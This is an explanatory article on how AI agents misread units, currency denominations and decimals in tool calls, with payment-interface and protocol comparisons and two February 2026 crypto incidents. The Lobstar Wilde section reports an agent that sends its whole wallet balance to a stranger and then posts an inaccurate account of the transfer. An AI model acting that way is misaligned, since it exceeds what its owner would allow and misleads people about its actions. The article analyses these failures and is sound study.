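# Misreading units, currency denominations and numeric formats in AI agents' tool calls

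## How a well-formed number in a tool call can mean the wrong quantity

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software. The model on its own only produces text, so a developer gives it tools, which are named functions in a program. One tool might fetch a weather report, and another might open a customer's account. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for the program to run a named function with given arguments. The program runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model then writes another call or answers the user. A tool call can move real money. For example, the sample uses in *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, include issuing a refund for a lost order.

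Many arguments in tool calls are numbers with no unit attached. The unit is defined elsewhere, in the tool's documentation or the program's code. An agent can therefore choose the right sum of money, weight or delay and still write a number that the program treats as a different quantity.

### Tool calls and schemas

Developers describe each tool to the model with a schema: a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments, with their names, types, descriptions and any limits. In the format of Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide from another AI company, a tool has a name, a plain-text description and a schema for its input, all in JSON, a common notation for structured data. A bare-bones refund tool might look like this:

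```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "amount": { "type": "number" } },
    "required": ["amount"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's software copies the definition into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Unless someone adds more elsewhere in the prompt, these few lines are all that the model has to go on about this particular tool. Its call then takes this form:

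```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "name": "refund",
  "input": { "amount": 4200 }
}
```

Programmers shorten this to `refund(amount: 4200)`.

Suppose a shop owes a customer $42 and its agent sends a tool call with the amount 4200. The call is right if the tool counts in cents, but if it counts in dollars, the customer receives $4,200, a hundred times too much. The schema accepts the call either way because it requires only a number. This hypothetical example comes from *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co.

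Payment interfaces differ in the units they use for amounts. In Stripe's reference page *Create a refund*, the amount is a whole number in the currency's smallest unit, so $42 is 4200. In PayPal's *Refund captured payment*, a refund of $10.99 appears as "10.99", so $42 would be "42.00". PayPal also publishes a list of tools for agents, last updated in May 2026, where the amount of a refund is a number described only as "The refund amount". PayPal's other interface and a sample request on the same list, for an invoice at $150 an hour, both suggest that the number is in dollars, but a model that has only the refund description must guess.

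### The parts of a written quantity

A written quantity has several parts, and each can go wrong while the others stay right. First come the digits. Then there is the notation, meaning the separators that group the digits and any exponent that scales them: 4,200 and 4.2e3 are the same number in English usage, while a German reader may take the first for four and a fifth. Digits and notation together fix a number. The unit turns the number into an amount of something:

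quantity = number × unit

For money, the unit has two parts, the currency and the denomination, such as US dollars counted in cents. A currency code specifies only the currency. Verifone, another payment company, lets merchants refund PayPal payments through its own interface, and in Verifone's *PayPal Refund* the value "1099" with the code USD means $10.99. In PayPal's own interface, the same amount is written "10.99", also with the code USD. An agent that has the currency right therefore still needs to know the denomination. The number of minor units (the smallest units in which an interface counts a currency) also varies between currencies.

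Some interfaces keep the unit next to the number. The weather tool in OpenAI's guide returns a temperature of 25 and a second field containing the letter C. The refund call above has no such field, so the call itself doesn't specify the unit of 4200.

### Representation errors and judgment errors

An agent makes a representation error when it intends the right quantity but uses a wrong one because it misread or miswrote a unit, denomination or number format. It makes a judgment error when it uses the quantity it intended, but that quantity is wrong because the agent chose badly or believed something false about the situation. A bank statement may look the same after either error.

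Whether a wrong amount is a representation error or a judgment error depends on what quantity the agent believed it was sending. "Believed" can be taken loosely here, because agents usually write text around their calls, in working notes or in a message to the customer, and that text often gives the sum with its unit. For example, an agent might send 4200 to a tool that counts in dollars, which pays out $4,200. If the agent told the customer that $42 was on its way, it made a representation error. If it misread the shop's returns policy, concluded that the shop must refund an entire $4,200 order, and told the customer to expect $4,200, it made a judgment error. The call is identical in both cases, but in the second it did what the agent meant, so a clearer schema would not have prevented the error.

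A weakness of the test is that a model may copy "$42" from the customer's complaint into its reply without having determined what the 4200 in its call stood for. If no surrounding text gives a unit, an investigator can only infer the model's belief about the unit from the number itself.

A wrong belief about a balance is harder to classify. Suppose the shop tells its agent to pay out whatever store credit a customer has left. The agent calls a balance tool, which returns 4200, in cents. The agent reads this as dollars and orders a payment of $4,200 through a tool that takes amounts in dollars. Applied to the payment alone, the test classifies this as a judgment error, because the agent sent the amount it believed it was sending. But it chose that amount because it had misread the denomination one call earlier. The definitions seem to support both classifications because the agent was right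 to intend to pay the whole balance but wrong to intend to pay $4,200.

It seems best to ask the question of every number that passes between the model and a tool, in either direction, and to classify the case by the first number that went wrong. By that rule, the misread balance is a representation error, which carried over into the payment. If the agent had instead relied on an old note that the balance was $4,200, and the customer had since spent most of it, the agent would have read and written every number correctly, and the same payment would be a judgment error. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the earlier tool results as well as the payment record.

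Whichever label applies, part of the fault for a mistaken refund would lie with whoever wrote the minimal schema above. OpenAI advises developers to ask whether an intern could use a function correctly with only the information that the model has. An intern given this schema would have to ask whether the amount is in dollars or cents.

### Scale factors and silent errors

The scale factor of an error is the ratio of the quantity executed to the quantity intended. When the agent has the wrong unit in mind, the number it sends appears in both quantities and cancels:

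scale factor = (number × tool's unit) ÷ (number × agent's unit) = tool's unit ÷ agent's unit

For a tool that counts dollars and an agent that writes cents, this is 100 whatever the sum. A $5 refund becomes $500, and a $42 refund becomes $4,200. The opposite mistake, 42 sent to a tool that counts cents, has a scale factor of 0.01, and the customer receives 42 cents. (Temperature scales with different zero points have no single factor of this kind, because the conversion adds as well as multiplies.)

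A number that is wrong by a factor of exactly 100 or 1,000 is some evidence of a representation error, because judgment errors can be off by any factor. It is far from proof, since the agent that misread the returns policy also overpaid by a factor of exactly 100.

The fault is much older than AI agents. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in pound-seconds instead of the required newton-seconds, which made the figures too low by a factor of 4.45, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999).

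A silent error is a wrong value that passes every format check and that the program executes without an error message. Whether a mistake is silent can depend on circumstances unrelated to the mistake. For example, Stripe rejects any refund larger than what remains of the original charge. Suppose a tool takes dollars and converts them to cents for Stripe, and an agent sends it 4200 for a $42 refund. If the whole order cost $42, Stripe rejects the refund and returns an error. If the $42 was for one missing part of a $6,000 order, the customer gets $4,200 and no error appears. Errors that make a refund too small never reach Stripe's limit. An agent that sends 42 directly to Stripe refunds 42 cents, and the call succeeds.

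### Why a type check passes a wrong unit

Checks on the form of a call have become very reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode, which stops the model from writing arguments that break the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Strict mode makes the model supply the number 2, where it might otherwise supply the word "two" or the digit 2 in quotation marks, which a program treats as text.

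The method, explained in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), filters the model's output. Software first converts the schema into a grammar. The model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and lowers the probability of all the others to effectively zero. After `"amount":`, for example, it allows a digit but not a letter. In OpenAI's own tests with complicated schemas, a GPT-4o model constrained this way matched the schema every time, while an older GPT-4 model without the constraint did so less than 40% of the time.

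A type check on a tool call cannot catch a wrong unit. It accepts both 42 and 4200 because both are numbers. It examines only the number, but the quantity also depends on the unit, which the call does not contain. If the tool's unit changed from cents to dollars, the same call would still pass, even though it would now mean a different amount. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI warned that the values inside correctly formed output could still be wrong.

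OpenAI's *Structured outputs* lets a developer specify a number's minimum or maximum as well as its type, or require it to be a multiple of something. These limits catch some unit errors by accident. If a tool takes dollars and has a maximum of 500, a $42 refund sent in cents as 4200 fails, but a $3 refund sent as 300 passes. In general, a maximum of M catches a hundredfold error only when the intended amount is more than M/100, so a shop that sometimes has to refund $5,000 gets no protection for refunds of $50 or less. Similarly, if an agent sends dollars to a tool that takes cents, a whole-number rule rejects 42.50 but accepts 42.

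A separate, required field for the unit forces the model to state a unit but cannot ensure that it is correct. OpenAI gives a sample schema for a temperature reading, with a value between −130 and 130 and a unit that must be F or C. Requiring the unit helps because the call then shows which scale the agent meant. However, the same limits apply to both scales, so a value of 25 passes with either letter.

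### Why a model might follow the wrong convention

A post on tianpan.co suggests that a capable model may write cents for a tool that expects dollars, or the reverse, because it falls back on whatever was common in its training text. In code written for Stripe, an amount of 100 means one dollar, but in much other code it means a hundred dollars. The model has seen both conventions many times, while the convention of the tool at hand may appear only once, in a line of documentation far back in the prompt. If that convention is the rarer one, the post argues, the model's default guess will be wrong.

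This is a hypothesis, and the post offers no measurements for it, but it fits how language models work, since they produce each piece of text according to probabilities that come partly from training and partly from the prompt. If dollars are the more common convention, as the post supposes for ordinary prose, then the typical error should be sending 42 to a tool that takes cents, and customers should mostly receive too little. The overpayment in the $42 example would require special circumstances, such as a tool that takes dollars in a conversation full of Stripe code.

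Other explanations predict different patterns of error. If the schema leaves out the unit, as in the bare-bones refund tool, the model has no stated convention to override, and the remedy is to state the unit. If the model identifies the right unit but converts the amount wrongly, say by multiplying by 100 twice, errors should go in both directions and persist when the documentation is clear. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the same model the same refund with the unit stated and unstated, and with surrounding text that favours one convention or the other. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) found that tool calls by 17 models were less accurate when the request needed conversion into the tool's unit or format. This result fits the hypothesis and simple conversion mistakes equally well.

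## Payment interfaces that count in cents, whole yen or fractions of a token

To pay someone through software, an agent usually has to convert the price into the unit that the payment interface uses, nearly always by multiplying by a power of ten. The right power depends on the currency, but it can also depend on the payment company, the type of request or the protocol version. If the agent picks the wrong power, the payment can be ten, a hundred or even a trillion times too large or too small.

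### Why interfaces count in whole cents

Many payment interfaces take amounts as integers because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. Binary floating point, the usual format for fractions, builds them from halves, quarters, eighths and so on. It can hold 0.25 exactly, but no finite sum of these parts equals 0.10, so the computer stores the nearest value it can. Of the hundred possible cent values in a dollar price, only .00, .25, .50 and .75 are stored exactly.

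These tiny errors can grow to a whole cent when a program rounds. In the programming language JavaScript, 19.99 × 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the fraction then charges $19.98. Sample code from Monad, a blockchain network, similarly multiplies an amount in a dollar token by a million and rounds down, which turns 2.01 into 2009999, one unit short. A program that counts in whole cents from the start avoids this because adding and subtracting integers of ordinary size is exact, but the number in the request no longer looks like the price.

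### The rule for dollars, yen and dinars

Interfaces that count in minor units share one rule:

integer sent = amount × 10^d

Here d is the number of decimals the interface assigns to the currency. For US dollars d is 2, so $10 becomes 1000. For yen d is 0, because the yen has no smaller unit in use, so ¥10 stays 10. Stripe's *Supported currencies* gives both examples. Bahraini and Kuwaiti dinars divide into a thousand parts, so d is 3. 10 Bahraini dinars therefore become 10000 in *Currency codes*, a reference page from Adyen, another payment company.

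Most currencies have two decimal places. Checkout.com's *Format the amount value* (2026) lists 15 currencies with no decimal places and seven with three. Checkout.com divides amounts in all other currencies by 100. It also requires amounts in the seven three-decimal currencies to end in 0, so 1001 is not a valid amount in dinars.

Some payment interfaces, including PayPal's and IXOPAY's, take dollar amounts with a decimal point instead of as integers. In IXOPAY, for example, $15.75 is written as 15.75. An agent that works with several payment companies therefore has to know whether each one requires it to multiply the amount and, if so, by how much.

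### Providers that disagree about the same currency

The international standard ISO 4217 defines currency codes such as USD and sets the number of decimals for each currency, but payment companies depart from those numbers in different ways.

The Chilean peso has no decimals in ISO 4217, the currency standard. WeTravel's *Pricing and currency units* follows the standard, so 45 pesos is sent as 45. Stripe also lists the peso as a zero-decimal currency. Checkout.com, however, multiplies peso amounts by 100 and requires the last two digits to be 00, so 1,050 pesos is sent as 105000. Adyen also uses two decimals for the peso and notes that this differs from the standard, so code that is correct for Stripe charges a hundredth of the price at Adyen.

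The format can vary even within one company. Checkout.com exempts some authentication requests, which check a cardholder's identity, from its peso rule, so the same sale may need the same price in two forms. When a developer creates a full trip in WeTravel, three fields (the trip option's price, its deposit and any discount given as an amount) accept only whole currency units, though the amounts are still written in cents. A price of $120 is 12000, but 12099 returns an error. The restriction doesn't apply to installments, price adjustments or currencies without decimals.

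Stripe has four special cases of its own:

- The Icelandic króna no longer has decimals, but for compatibility with older software Stripe still counts it in hundredths. A charge of 5 krónur is 500, and the last two digits must be 00.
- The Ugandan shilling follows the same rule as the króna. But it also appears in Stripe's list of zero-decimal currencies, where the amount needs no multiplication.
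- The Hungarian forint and the New Taiwan dollar have two decimals in charges, but payouts to the merchant's bank must be whole. A merchant with a balance of 10.45 forint can pay out 1000, meaning 10 forint, but not 1045.

The two entries for the Ugandan shilling contradict each other. The special case is probably the one to follow, since it includes a reason and a worked example. But an agent that finds only the list would send 5000 to charge 5,000 shillings and, if the special case is right, would charge only 50.

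Adyen and Stripe count the króna in hundredths, while Checkout.com counts whole krónur. Adyen and Checkout.com count whole shillings, unlike Stripe. Adyen uses no decimals for the Indonesian rupiah, contrary to the standard, while Stripe uses two.

A merchant can now change d as well. In April 2026, commercetools (2026), which sells software for online shops, began to let each project override the standard's number of decimals, which its platform had previously enforced. An agent that works for two shops on this platform can no longer assume that the Czech koruna has the same number of decimals in both.

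Payment companies could help by supplying d in a form that programs can look up. A user asked for this in a GitHub discussion of Stripe's programming library. A maintainer replied that a list built into the library would become wrong once Stripe added another zero-decimal currency, and suggested an online lookup as a possible alternative. A list that a language model memorized during training would go out of date in the same way.

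### Tokens with six or eighteen decimals

Digital tokens follow the same rule with larger values of d. A token's smallest unit is called its atomic unit, and the token's number of decimals determines how many atomic units make one token. USDC, a token whose issuer keeps its value at one US dollar, has six decimals on the networks discussed here. One USDC is 1000000 atomic units, and 10000 units are 0.01 USDC, according to documentation from Avalanche, another blockchain network. An amount of 100000 therefore means 0.10 USDC, or ten cents.

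Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, has 18 decimal places, so a tenth of an ether, counted in the smallest unit, is a 1 followed by 17 zeros. Integers this long don't fit in some common number formats, which is one reason token interfaces usually write amounts as strings of digits in quotation marks.

Unlike a currency code, a token's identifier may give an agent no hint of how many decimals the token has. In a sample payment request from Fireblocks, a digital-asset infrastructure company, the amount is "10000" and the token appears as a contract address, a 42-character string that points to the token's program on the blockchain. To know whether the token has six decimals or 18, an agent has to recognize the address or look the token up.

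### How agent payment protocols write an amount

Companies have also published protocols for agents that buy things. These protocols define the messages between the buyer's agent, the seller and the companies that move the money. At least five appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they do not all use the same price format.

*x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025) introduced a protocol of the same name from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. When an agent requests a paid web service, the server replies with a price, and the agent's software pays and repeats the request. In the second version of x402, the price is a string in atomic units. A second field identifies the asset by its contract address or, for ordinary money, by its ISO 4217 code. The first version called the price field "maxAmountRequired". According to x402's *TypeScript v2 Changelog*, the second version renamed it "amount"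 because the old name did not suit every payment scheme, and the scheme determines what the amount means.

Stripe and Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) on 18 March 2026, according to Forkast's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*. In MPP's *Charge*, the amount is also a string in base units, the smallest units of the currency or token.

Developers who use these protocols may still write ordinary decimals, because other software does the conversion. MPP's developer kit takes an amount such as '1.00'. A tool described in *x402 payments*, from the Base blockchain network, lets an assistant limit what it will pay, using a decimal such as "0.10". An assistant can therefore see ten cents written as "100000" in the seller's message and "0.10" in its own tool. If it copied the seller's number into the tool, it would set a limit of 100,000 USDC. The purchase would still cost ten cents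 and need the user's approval, but the limit would be too high to protect against overpayment.

Protocols for ordinary shopping mostly give amounts as integers in minor units, such as cents. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard that Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. A sample checkout from Stripe has a total of 2000 and the currency "usd", which means $20 under Stripe's usual rule.

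*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) introduced Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. UCP also uses integers, but its *Schema Reference* (2026) describes a price as in "minor (cents) currency units". This is clear for dollars and euros. For yen, an agent has to choose between "minor", which means leaving the amount unchanged, and "cents", which suggests multiplying it by 100.

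UCP is more careful with quantities of goods. In the version of August 2026, covered by UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a quantity can have both a unit and a scale, which plays the part of d. If bananas cost 79 cents a pound, and the scale is 2, a quantity of 150 means 1.50 pounds:

79 × 150 × 10^-2 = 118.5, which the seller rounds to 119 cents

The protocol also forbids silent conversion. In one example, an agent orders 2.75 pounds of fasteners, sent as 275 hundredths of a pound, from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram. The supplier may convert the order to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning, or reject the change and explain which unit it uses. It may not treat the 275 as hundredths of a kilogram. If the agent leaves the unit out of its request, however, the supplier applies its own unit and reports it back, and the agent has to notice any difference. The sample messages contain no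 equivalent for prices, where the scale still has to come from the currency code.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, changed its format for amounts of money between versions. In version 0.1, the price of a $120 pair of shoes is written as 120.0. In version 0.2, described in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the amount is an integer in minor units (cents, for dollars), so $279.99 is 27999. Version 0.2 also renamed the field from "value" to "amount", so an old message should fail a format check. But an agent that learned the old examples could still write 120 in the new field, where it means $1.20.

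The newer documentation also mixes the two conventions. A payment mandate in AP2 is a signed authorization to pay, and it can contain limits for an agent that shops while the user is away. One limit caps the size of a single payment, and its definition requires an integer in cents. The short example below the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars, while a longer example on the same page has 20000 for the same field. A separate limit on total spending has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which repeats these definitions, one pair of sneakers costs 199.0 in the decoded checkout and 19900 in the payment mandate.

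A type check would reject 100.50 in the first limit, but it might well accept 100.00, because JSON Schema, the usual schema language, counts a number with only zeros after the decimal point as an integer. A user's $100 limit would then become $1, and the agent could buy almost nothing. The spending total could instead end up too high. If the agent writes a $1,000 budget as 100000, in cents, and the software that enforces it reads the number as dollars, the budget becomes $100,000.

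AP2 takes its decimals from ISO 4217, so an amount can also be misread when a payment passes to a company with its own list. A purchase of 10,000 Chilean pesos is 10000 in AP2. If software forwarded that integer unchanged to Adyen, which uses two decimals for the Chilean peso, the buyer would pay 100 pesos.

### What 10000 means under each convention

| Amount field | Meaning of 10000 |
|---|---|
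| US dollars at PayPal or in AP2 0.1 | $10,000 |
| US dollars at Stripe, Adyen or Checkout.com, or in UCP or AP2 0.2 | $100 |
| Yen at Stripe, Adyen or Checkout.com | ¥10,000 |
| Bahraini dinars at Adyen or Checkout.com | 10 dinars |
| Chilean pesos at Stripe or WeTravel | 10,000 pesos |
| Chilean pesos at Adyen or Checkout.com | 100 pesos |
| Icelandic krónur at Checkout.com | 10,000 krónur |
| Icelandic krónur at Stripe or Adyen | 100 krónur |
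| USDC with six decimals in x402 or MPP | 0.01 USDC, about one cent |
| Ether in atomic units | a hundred-trillionth of an ether |

For dollars and dollar tokens alone, the same five digits range from $10,000 down to one cent, a factor of a million.

### When an error makes the payment larger

The direction of an error follows from the rule. If an agent assumes a decimals and the interface uses d, the agent sends amount × 10^a and the interface divides by 10^d. Therefore:

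scale factor = 10^(a − d)

The payment is too large when the agent assumes more decimals (a) than the interface uses (d), and too small when it assumes fewer. An agent that sends dollars to a field in cents (a = 0, d = 2) pays 1/100 of the price, and one that sends cents to a field in dollars pays 100 times the price. An agent that treats yen like dollars and multiplies by 100 also pays 100 times too much, so a ¥5,000 hotel room costs ¥500,000. If it multiplies dinars by 100, it pays only a tenth of the price, because the interface expects three decimals.

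An agent that always assumes two decimals would overpay in the 15 currencies that Checkout.com counts in whole units and underpay in the seven with three decimals. It would nearly always underpay in digital tokens, which tend to have many more decimals. If it wrote one dollar as 100 in USDC, for example, it would pay a hundredth of a cent. Large overpayments in tokens require a different mistake, such as assuming 18 decimals for a token with six, which multiplies the payment by 10^12 and turns $5 into $5 trillion.

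In x402 and MPP, the seller writes the price and the buyer's agent reads it. The formula still holds, but here it gives the ratio of the real price to the price the agent believes. Suppose a seller asks for 5000000000 atomic units of USDC, which is $5,000. An agent that assumed 18 decimals would read this as a tiny fraction of a cent and might agree. An agent that assumed two decimals would read it as $50 million and refuse. The misreading would affect whether the agent buys, but not the amount it pays if it does.

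### Which mistakes are rejected and which go through

Some interfaces reject a number because of its form. Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts* covers an error that appears when a program sends a fraction or a string instead of an integer. The advice for fixing it begins with an instruction to use the smallest denomination, so an agent that had sent dollars would learn its mistake by reading it. However, a whole number of dollars causes no error, as with any rule that only requires an integer. PayPal similarly rejects decimal amounts in currencies without decimals, so it would catch 5000.50 in yen but not 500000.

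Minimum amounts catch some payments that are too small. Stripe refuses most dollar charges below $0.50. If an agent sends 42 to charge $42, Stripe treats this as 42 cents and refuses it, whereas a refund with the same mistake would succeed. The minimum catches this mistake only for charges under $50, so an agent that sends 80 for an $80 charge collects 80 cents. Stripe's minimum for machine payments in stablecoins such as USDC is 0.01 USDC. If a seller's agent wrote a price in cents into a field that counts atomic units, this minimum would block every price below $100.

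Upper limits are much looser. Stripe accepts amounts of up to eight digits in most currencies, which for dollars means $999,999.99. An agent that multiplied a dollar price by 100 twice would exceed this limit only if the price was $10,000 or more. The ¥500,000 hotel charge is an integer, well above the ¥50 minimum and far below the maximum, so none of these checks would stop it, though the customer's bank might.

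Some payment interfaces require amounts to end in one or more zeros, which catches a unit error only when the wrong amount lacks those zeros. According to Stripe's *Deprecation of fractional ISK charges and refunds*, amounts in krónur must be multiples of 100 or they return an error. An agent that forgets to multiply by 100 gets this error for a price of 49,990 krónur, but for 50,000 krónur it sends 50000, which is valid, and the customer pays 500. WeTravel's check on trip prices rejects 120 for a $120 trip but accepts 1200 for a $1,200 trip and sets the price at $12. At Checkout.com, an agent that assumes dinars have two decimals instead of three sends 512 for 5.12, which is invalid, but 510 for 5.10, which is valid and a tenth of the price. Round prices are common, so these rules probably miss many unit errors.

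Checkout.com requires peso amounts to end in 00 but does not enforce this reliably. It warns that amounts without the final 00 "may still be accepted", in which case the customer may pay the wrong sum. An agent that sends 1050 for 1,050 pesos therefore cannot treat a successful response as evidence that it used the right format.

For tokens, the account balance is the main barrier to a very large overpayment. A transfer of five trillion USDC fails because nobody has that much. If the agent makes the opposite mistake and sends 5000000 atomic units for 5 ether, the balance covers the transfer and the recipient gets five trillionths of an ether.

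## Two cryptocurrency losses of February 2026 and their disputed causes

An agent can't send more than its wallet holds, but it can send all of it by mistake. On 22 February 2026, an agent named Lobstar Wilde sent its entire balance after a stranger on the internet asked it for about $300. A week earlier, the lending service Moonwell had run up $1.78 million of bad debt because its software treated a price in ether as a price in dollars. Some observers blamed Lobstar Wilde's loss on misplaced decimals, but the evidence for this is weak. Some also blamed Moonwell's loss on the AI model that had helped write the software. Moonwell's unit error is beyond dispute, but it is much less clear that the model made it.

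### How Lobstar Wilde emptied its wallet

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. He gave it an account on the social network X and a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour and put 5% of the supply into its wallet. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help, often with a cutting remark, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

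On 22 February, a user named Treasure David told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him 52,439,283 LOBSTAR, according to Chloe's *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (2026). The agent then posted that it had tried to send a beggar "four dollars" and had accidentally given away all its holdings.

The agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars, HodlFM (2026) gives $441,788 at the time of the transfer, and Pash later wrote of roughly $450,000. These are paper values, based on the rapidly changing price of a days-old token. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers and the sale pushed the price down. The $40,000 is probably a better estimate of what the agent could have got for the tokens.

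### The decimals explanation

On the day of the transfer, an X user named Branch posted an explanation, which HodlFM reproduces. Branch wrote that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL or $366, but sent a thousand times as many. According to the post, LOBSTAR has six decimals and USDC nine, and the agent sent the "RAW" amount. ForkLog repeats this explanation, describing the error as a misread raw response from the interface.

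Branch was right that LOBSTAR has six decimals, according to the token record published by Cyberscope, a security company. But USDC also has six on Solana, so confusing the two tokens' decimals would not change the amount sent. The explanation works if the agent confused LOBSTAR with SOL, which has nine decimals. An agent that assumes nine decimals for a token with six sends 10^(9 − 6), or 1,000, times too much.

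The word "raw" suggests a different mistake, because a raw amount is normally a count of atomic units. An agent that mistook atomic units of LOBSTAR for whole tokens would be wrong by a factor of a million. If it intended to send 52,439 tokens, it would have tried to send 52 billion, about 50 times as many as existed. The explanation therefore works only if the agent used SOL's decimals, and the reference to a raw amount must be dropped.

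The next test is whether 52,439 tokens were worth 4 SOL. They were worth $442 at HodlFM's valuation of the whole transfer and $250 at the agent's own, while Branch valued 4 SOL at $366 and Pash at $320. Neither token valuation matches either SOL figure, but they are close enough that the two amounts may have been equal at some moment that day.

Even a good match would prove little, because there seems to be no independent record of the number 52,439. Branch apparently got it by dividing the sum sent by 1,000, so the digits were bound to agree. The only real coincidence is that the tokens sent were worth roughly 1,000 times the 4 SOL requested (between about 680 and 1,380 times, from the figures above). If such ratios are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about a third of them fall within a factor of 1.5 of some power of ten, as this one does. Apparent "decimals errors" that match this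 closely should therefore appear quite often in losses that have nothing to do with decimals.

### The lost-memory explanation

Pash gave his own account, under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. It begins with a crash some hours before the transfer. The agent's conversation contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected every request in that session because each one included this message.

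When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to write important facts to disk and then replaces the older messages with a summary. But the summary requires a successful call to the model, and all calls were failing, so Pash had to start a new session. The agent kept the files describing its personality and tools but lost the conversation, which according to Pash was the only place where it had noted its 52 million LOBSTAR.

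Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. It rediscovered its habit of buying tokens and giving them to beggars, but not the state of its wallet. When Treasure David asked for 4 SOL, the agent bought that much LOBSTAR, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed that it had just bought them all. It should have calculated:

tokens bought = balance after purchase − balance before purchase

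The agent never looked up the balance before the purchase, in effect assuming it was zero, and then sent the entire balance. The only format check involved triggered the loss by rejecting a tool name that was too long. The transfer was well formed and went through without an error message.

### Which explanation fits the amount sent

The best evidence about the cause is that the agent sent its whole balance. It would have done so if it mistook that balance for the tokens it had just bought. Multiplying the intended amount by 1,000 would have emptied the wallet only if the agent owned exactly 1,000 times what it meant to give. With a smaller balance the transfer would normally have failed, and with a larger one tokens would have been left in the wallet. The agent, Pash and SolanaFloor all report that it sent everything, which others could have checked on Solana's public ledger.

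The decimals explanation could still hold if some software cut an excessive request down to the available balance. But then 52,439,283 would only be the size of the balance, and one could not work out the agent's intended amount by dividing it by 1,000.

Chloe lists the wrong magnitude and the lost memory as two failures within one incident. They are better treated as competing explanations, because either one alone accounts for the entire excess. An agent that believed it had just bought 52 million tokens had no need to calculate that 4 SOL was worth 52,439 tokens.

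Pash's account has weaknesses too. He built the agent, and some people suspected a publicity stunt, though HodlFM found no public confirmation. His post quotes the error message from the crash but not the tool calls that led to the transfer. The post is also a little unclear about how much of its memory the agent had lost. It says that knowledge of the 52 million tokens existed only in a session the agent could no longer load, but also that the agent read the old transcripts, where it might have found its earlier balance checks. The agent may have overlooked them, but its mistake about the new purchase would be the same either way.

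The lost-memory explanation is still much the better one, and it makes the transfer a judgment error. The agent read the number of tokens correctly and knew which token it was. It was wrong about where the tokens had come from, which is a false belief about the situation, so clearer documentation of LOBSTAR's decimals would not have helped. (A limit on the size of a single transfer would have, under either explanation.)

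A misread format could still have contributed in one way. At the valuations above, $320 bought between 38,000 and 67,000 LOBSTAR, so the balance of 52 million should have looked far too large. The agent may not have compared the two numbers. But if it noticed the gap and attributed it to the token's decimals, a representation error contributed to the mistake. Only the agent's notes from those few seconds could show which happened.

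The agent's post after the transfer is weak evidence of the cause, partly because the agent wrote it to entertain its followers. Four dollars and 4 SOL are different amounts, and according to Pash, the agent spent about $300 on the gift. The agent may have confused the two units when it wrote the post, or it may have been joking.

### The missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that lend out tokens without a bank. Users deposit one token as collateral and borrow another. The protocol gets the collateral's price from an oracle, a program that supplies outside data. If the collateral is worth too little compared with the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it.

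One of the tokens that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, which represents ether that the exchange Coinbase has staked, or locked up to earn rewards. As the rewards accumulate, one cbETH becomes worth more than one ether. In February 2026, the ratio was about 1.12. To get a price in dollars, an oracle has to multiply two numbers:

dollars per cbETH = ether per cbETH × dollars per ether

2,200 ≈ 1.12 × 1,964

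On 15 February, Moonwell switched to a new configuration that left out the second factor. The oracle passed on the 1.12 unchanged, and the protocol, which expected dollars, valued a $2,200 token at $1.12. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes this explanation from Moonwell's incident report. Unlike in Lobstar Wilde's case, the market price provides an independent check on the intended number.

The unit was easy to find. *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, a reference page from the price-data supplier Chainlink, lists ETH as the quote asset, meaning the currency in which the price is expressed. But a program reading such a feed receives only the number 1.12, without the unit.

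The scale factor was 1.12 ÷ 2,200, or about 1/1,964. As the general formula for a wrong unit predicts, this is one dollar divided by the price of one ether, so it would have been different on another day. Confusing two currencies scales an amount by their exchange rate, not by a fixed power of ten as confusing cents with dollars does. Someone who searched a payment record only for errors by a factor of 100 or 1,000 would miss this one.

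### How one wrong price caused losses on both sides

Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000 in USDC. At the true price of $2,200 the loan was safe, but at $1.12 the collateral seemed to cover only about a thousandth of it. A bot could repay roughly one dollar of the loan and take the cbETH. The borrower would lose the token, and the remaining $999 would have no collateral and become bad debt, which is debt that nobody is likely to repay.

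According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an article from a site with anonymous writers that covers cryptocurrency losses, the bots started in the same block of transactions as the change. They took 1,096 cbETH. At the reported price, they would have had to repay only about $1,200 of loans for collateral worth $2.4 million.

The same low price that undervalued cbETH deposited as collateral also let other users borrow cbETH against very little collateral of another kind, because the protocol treated each cbETH as worth $1.12. These borrowers had no reason to return the cbETH. Of the $1,779,045 of bad debt, $1,033,393 was in cbETH, and most of the rest was in a form of ether and in USDC.

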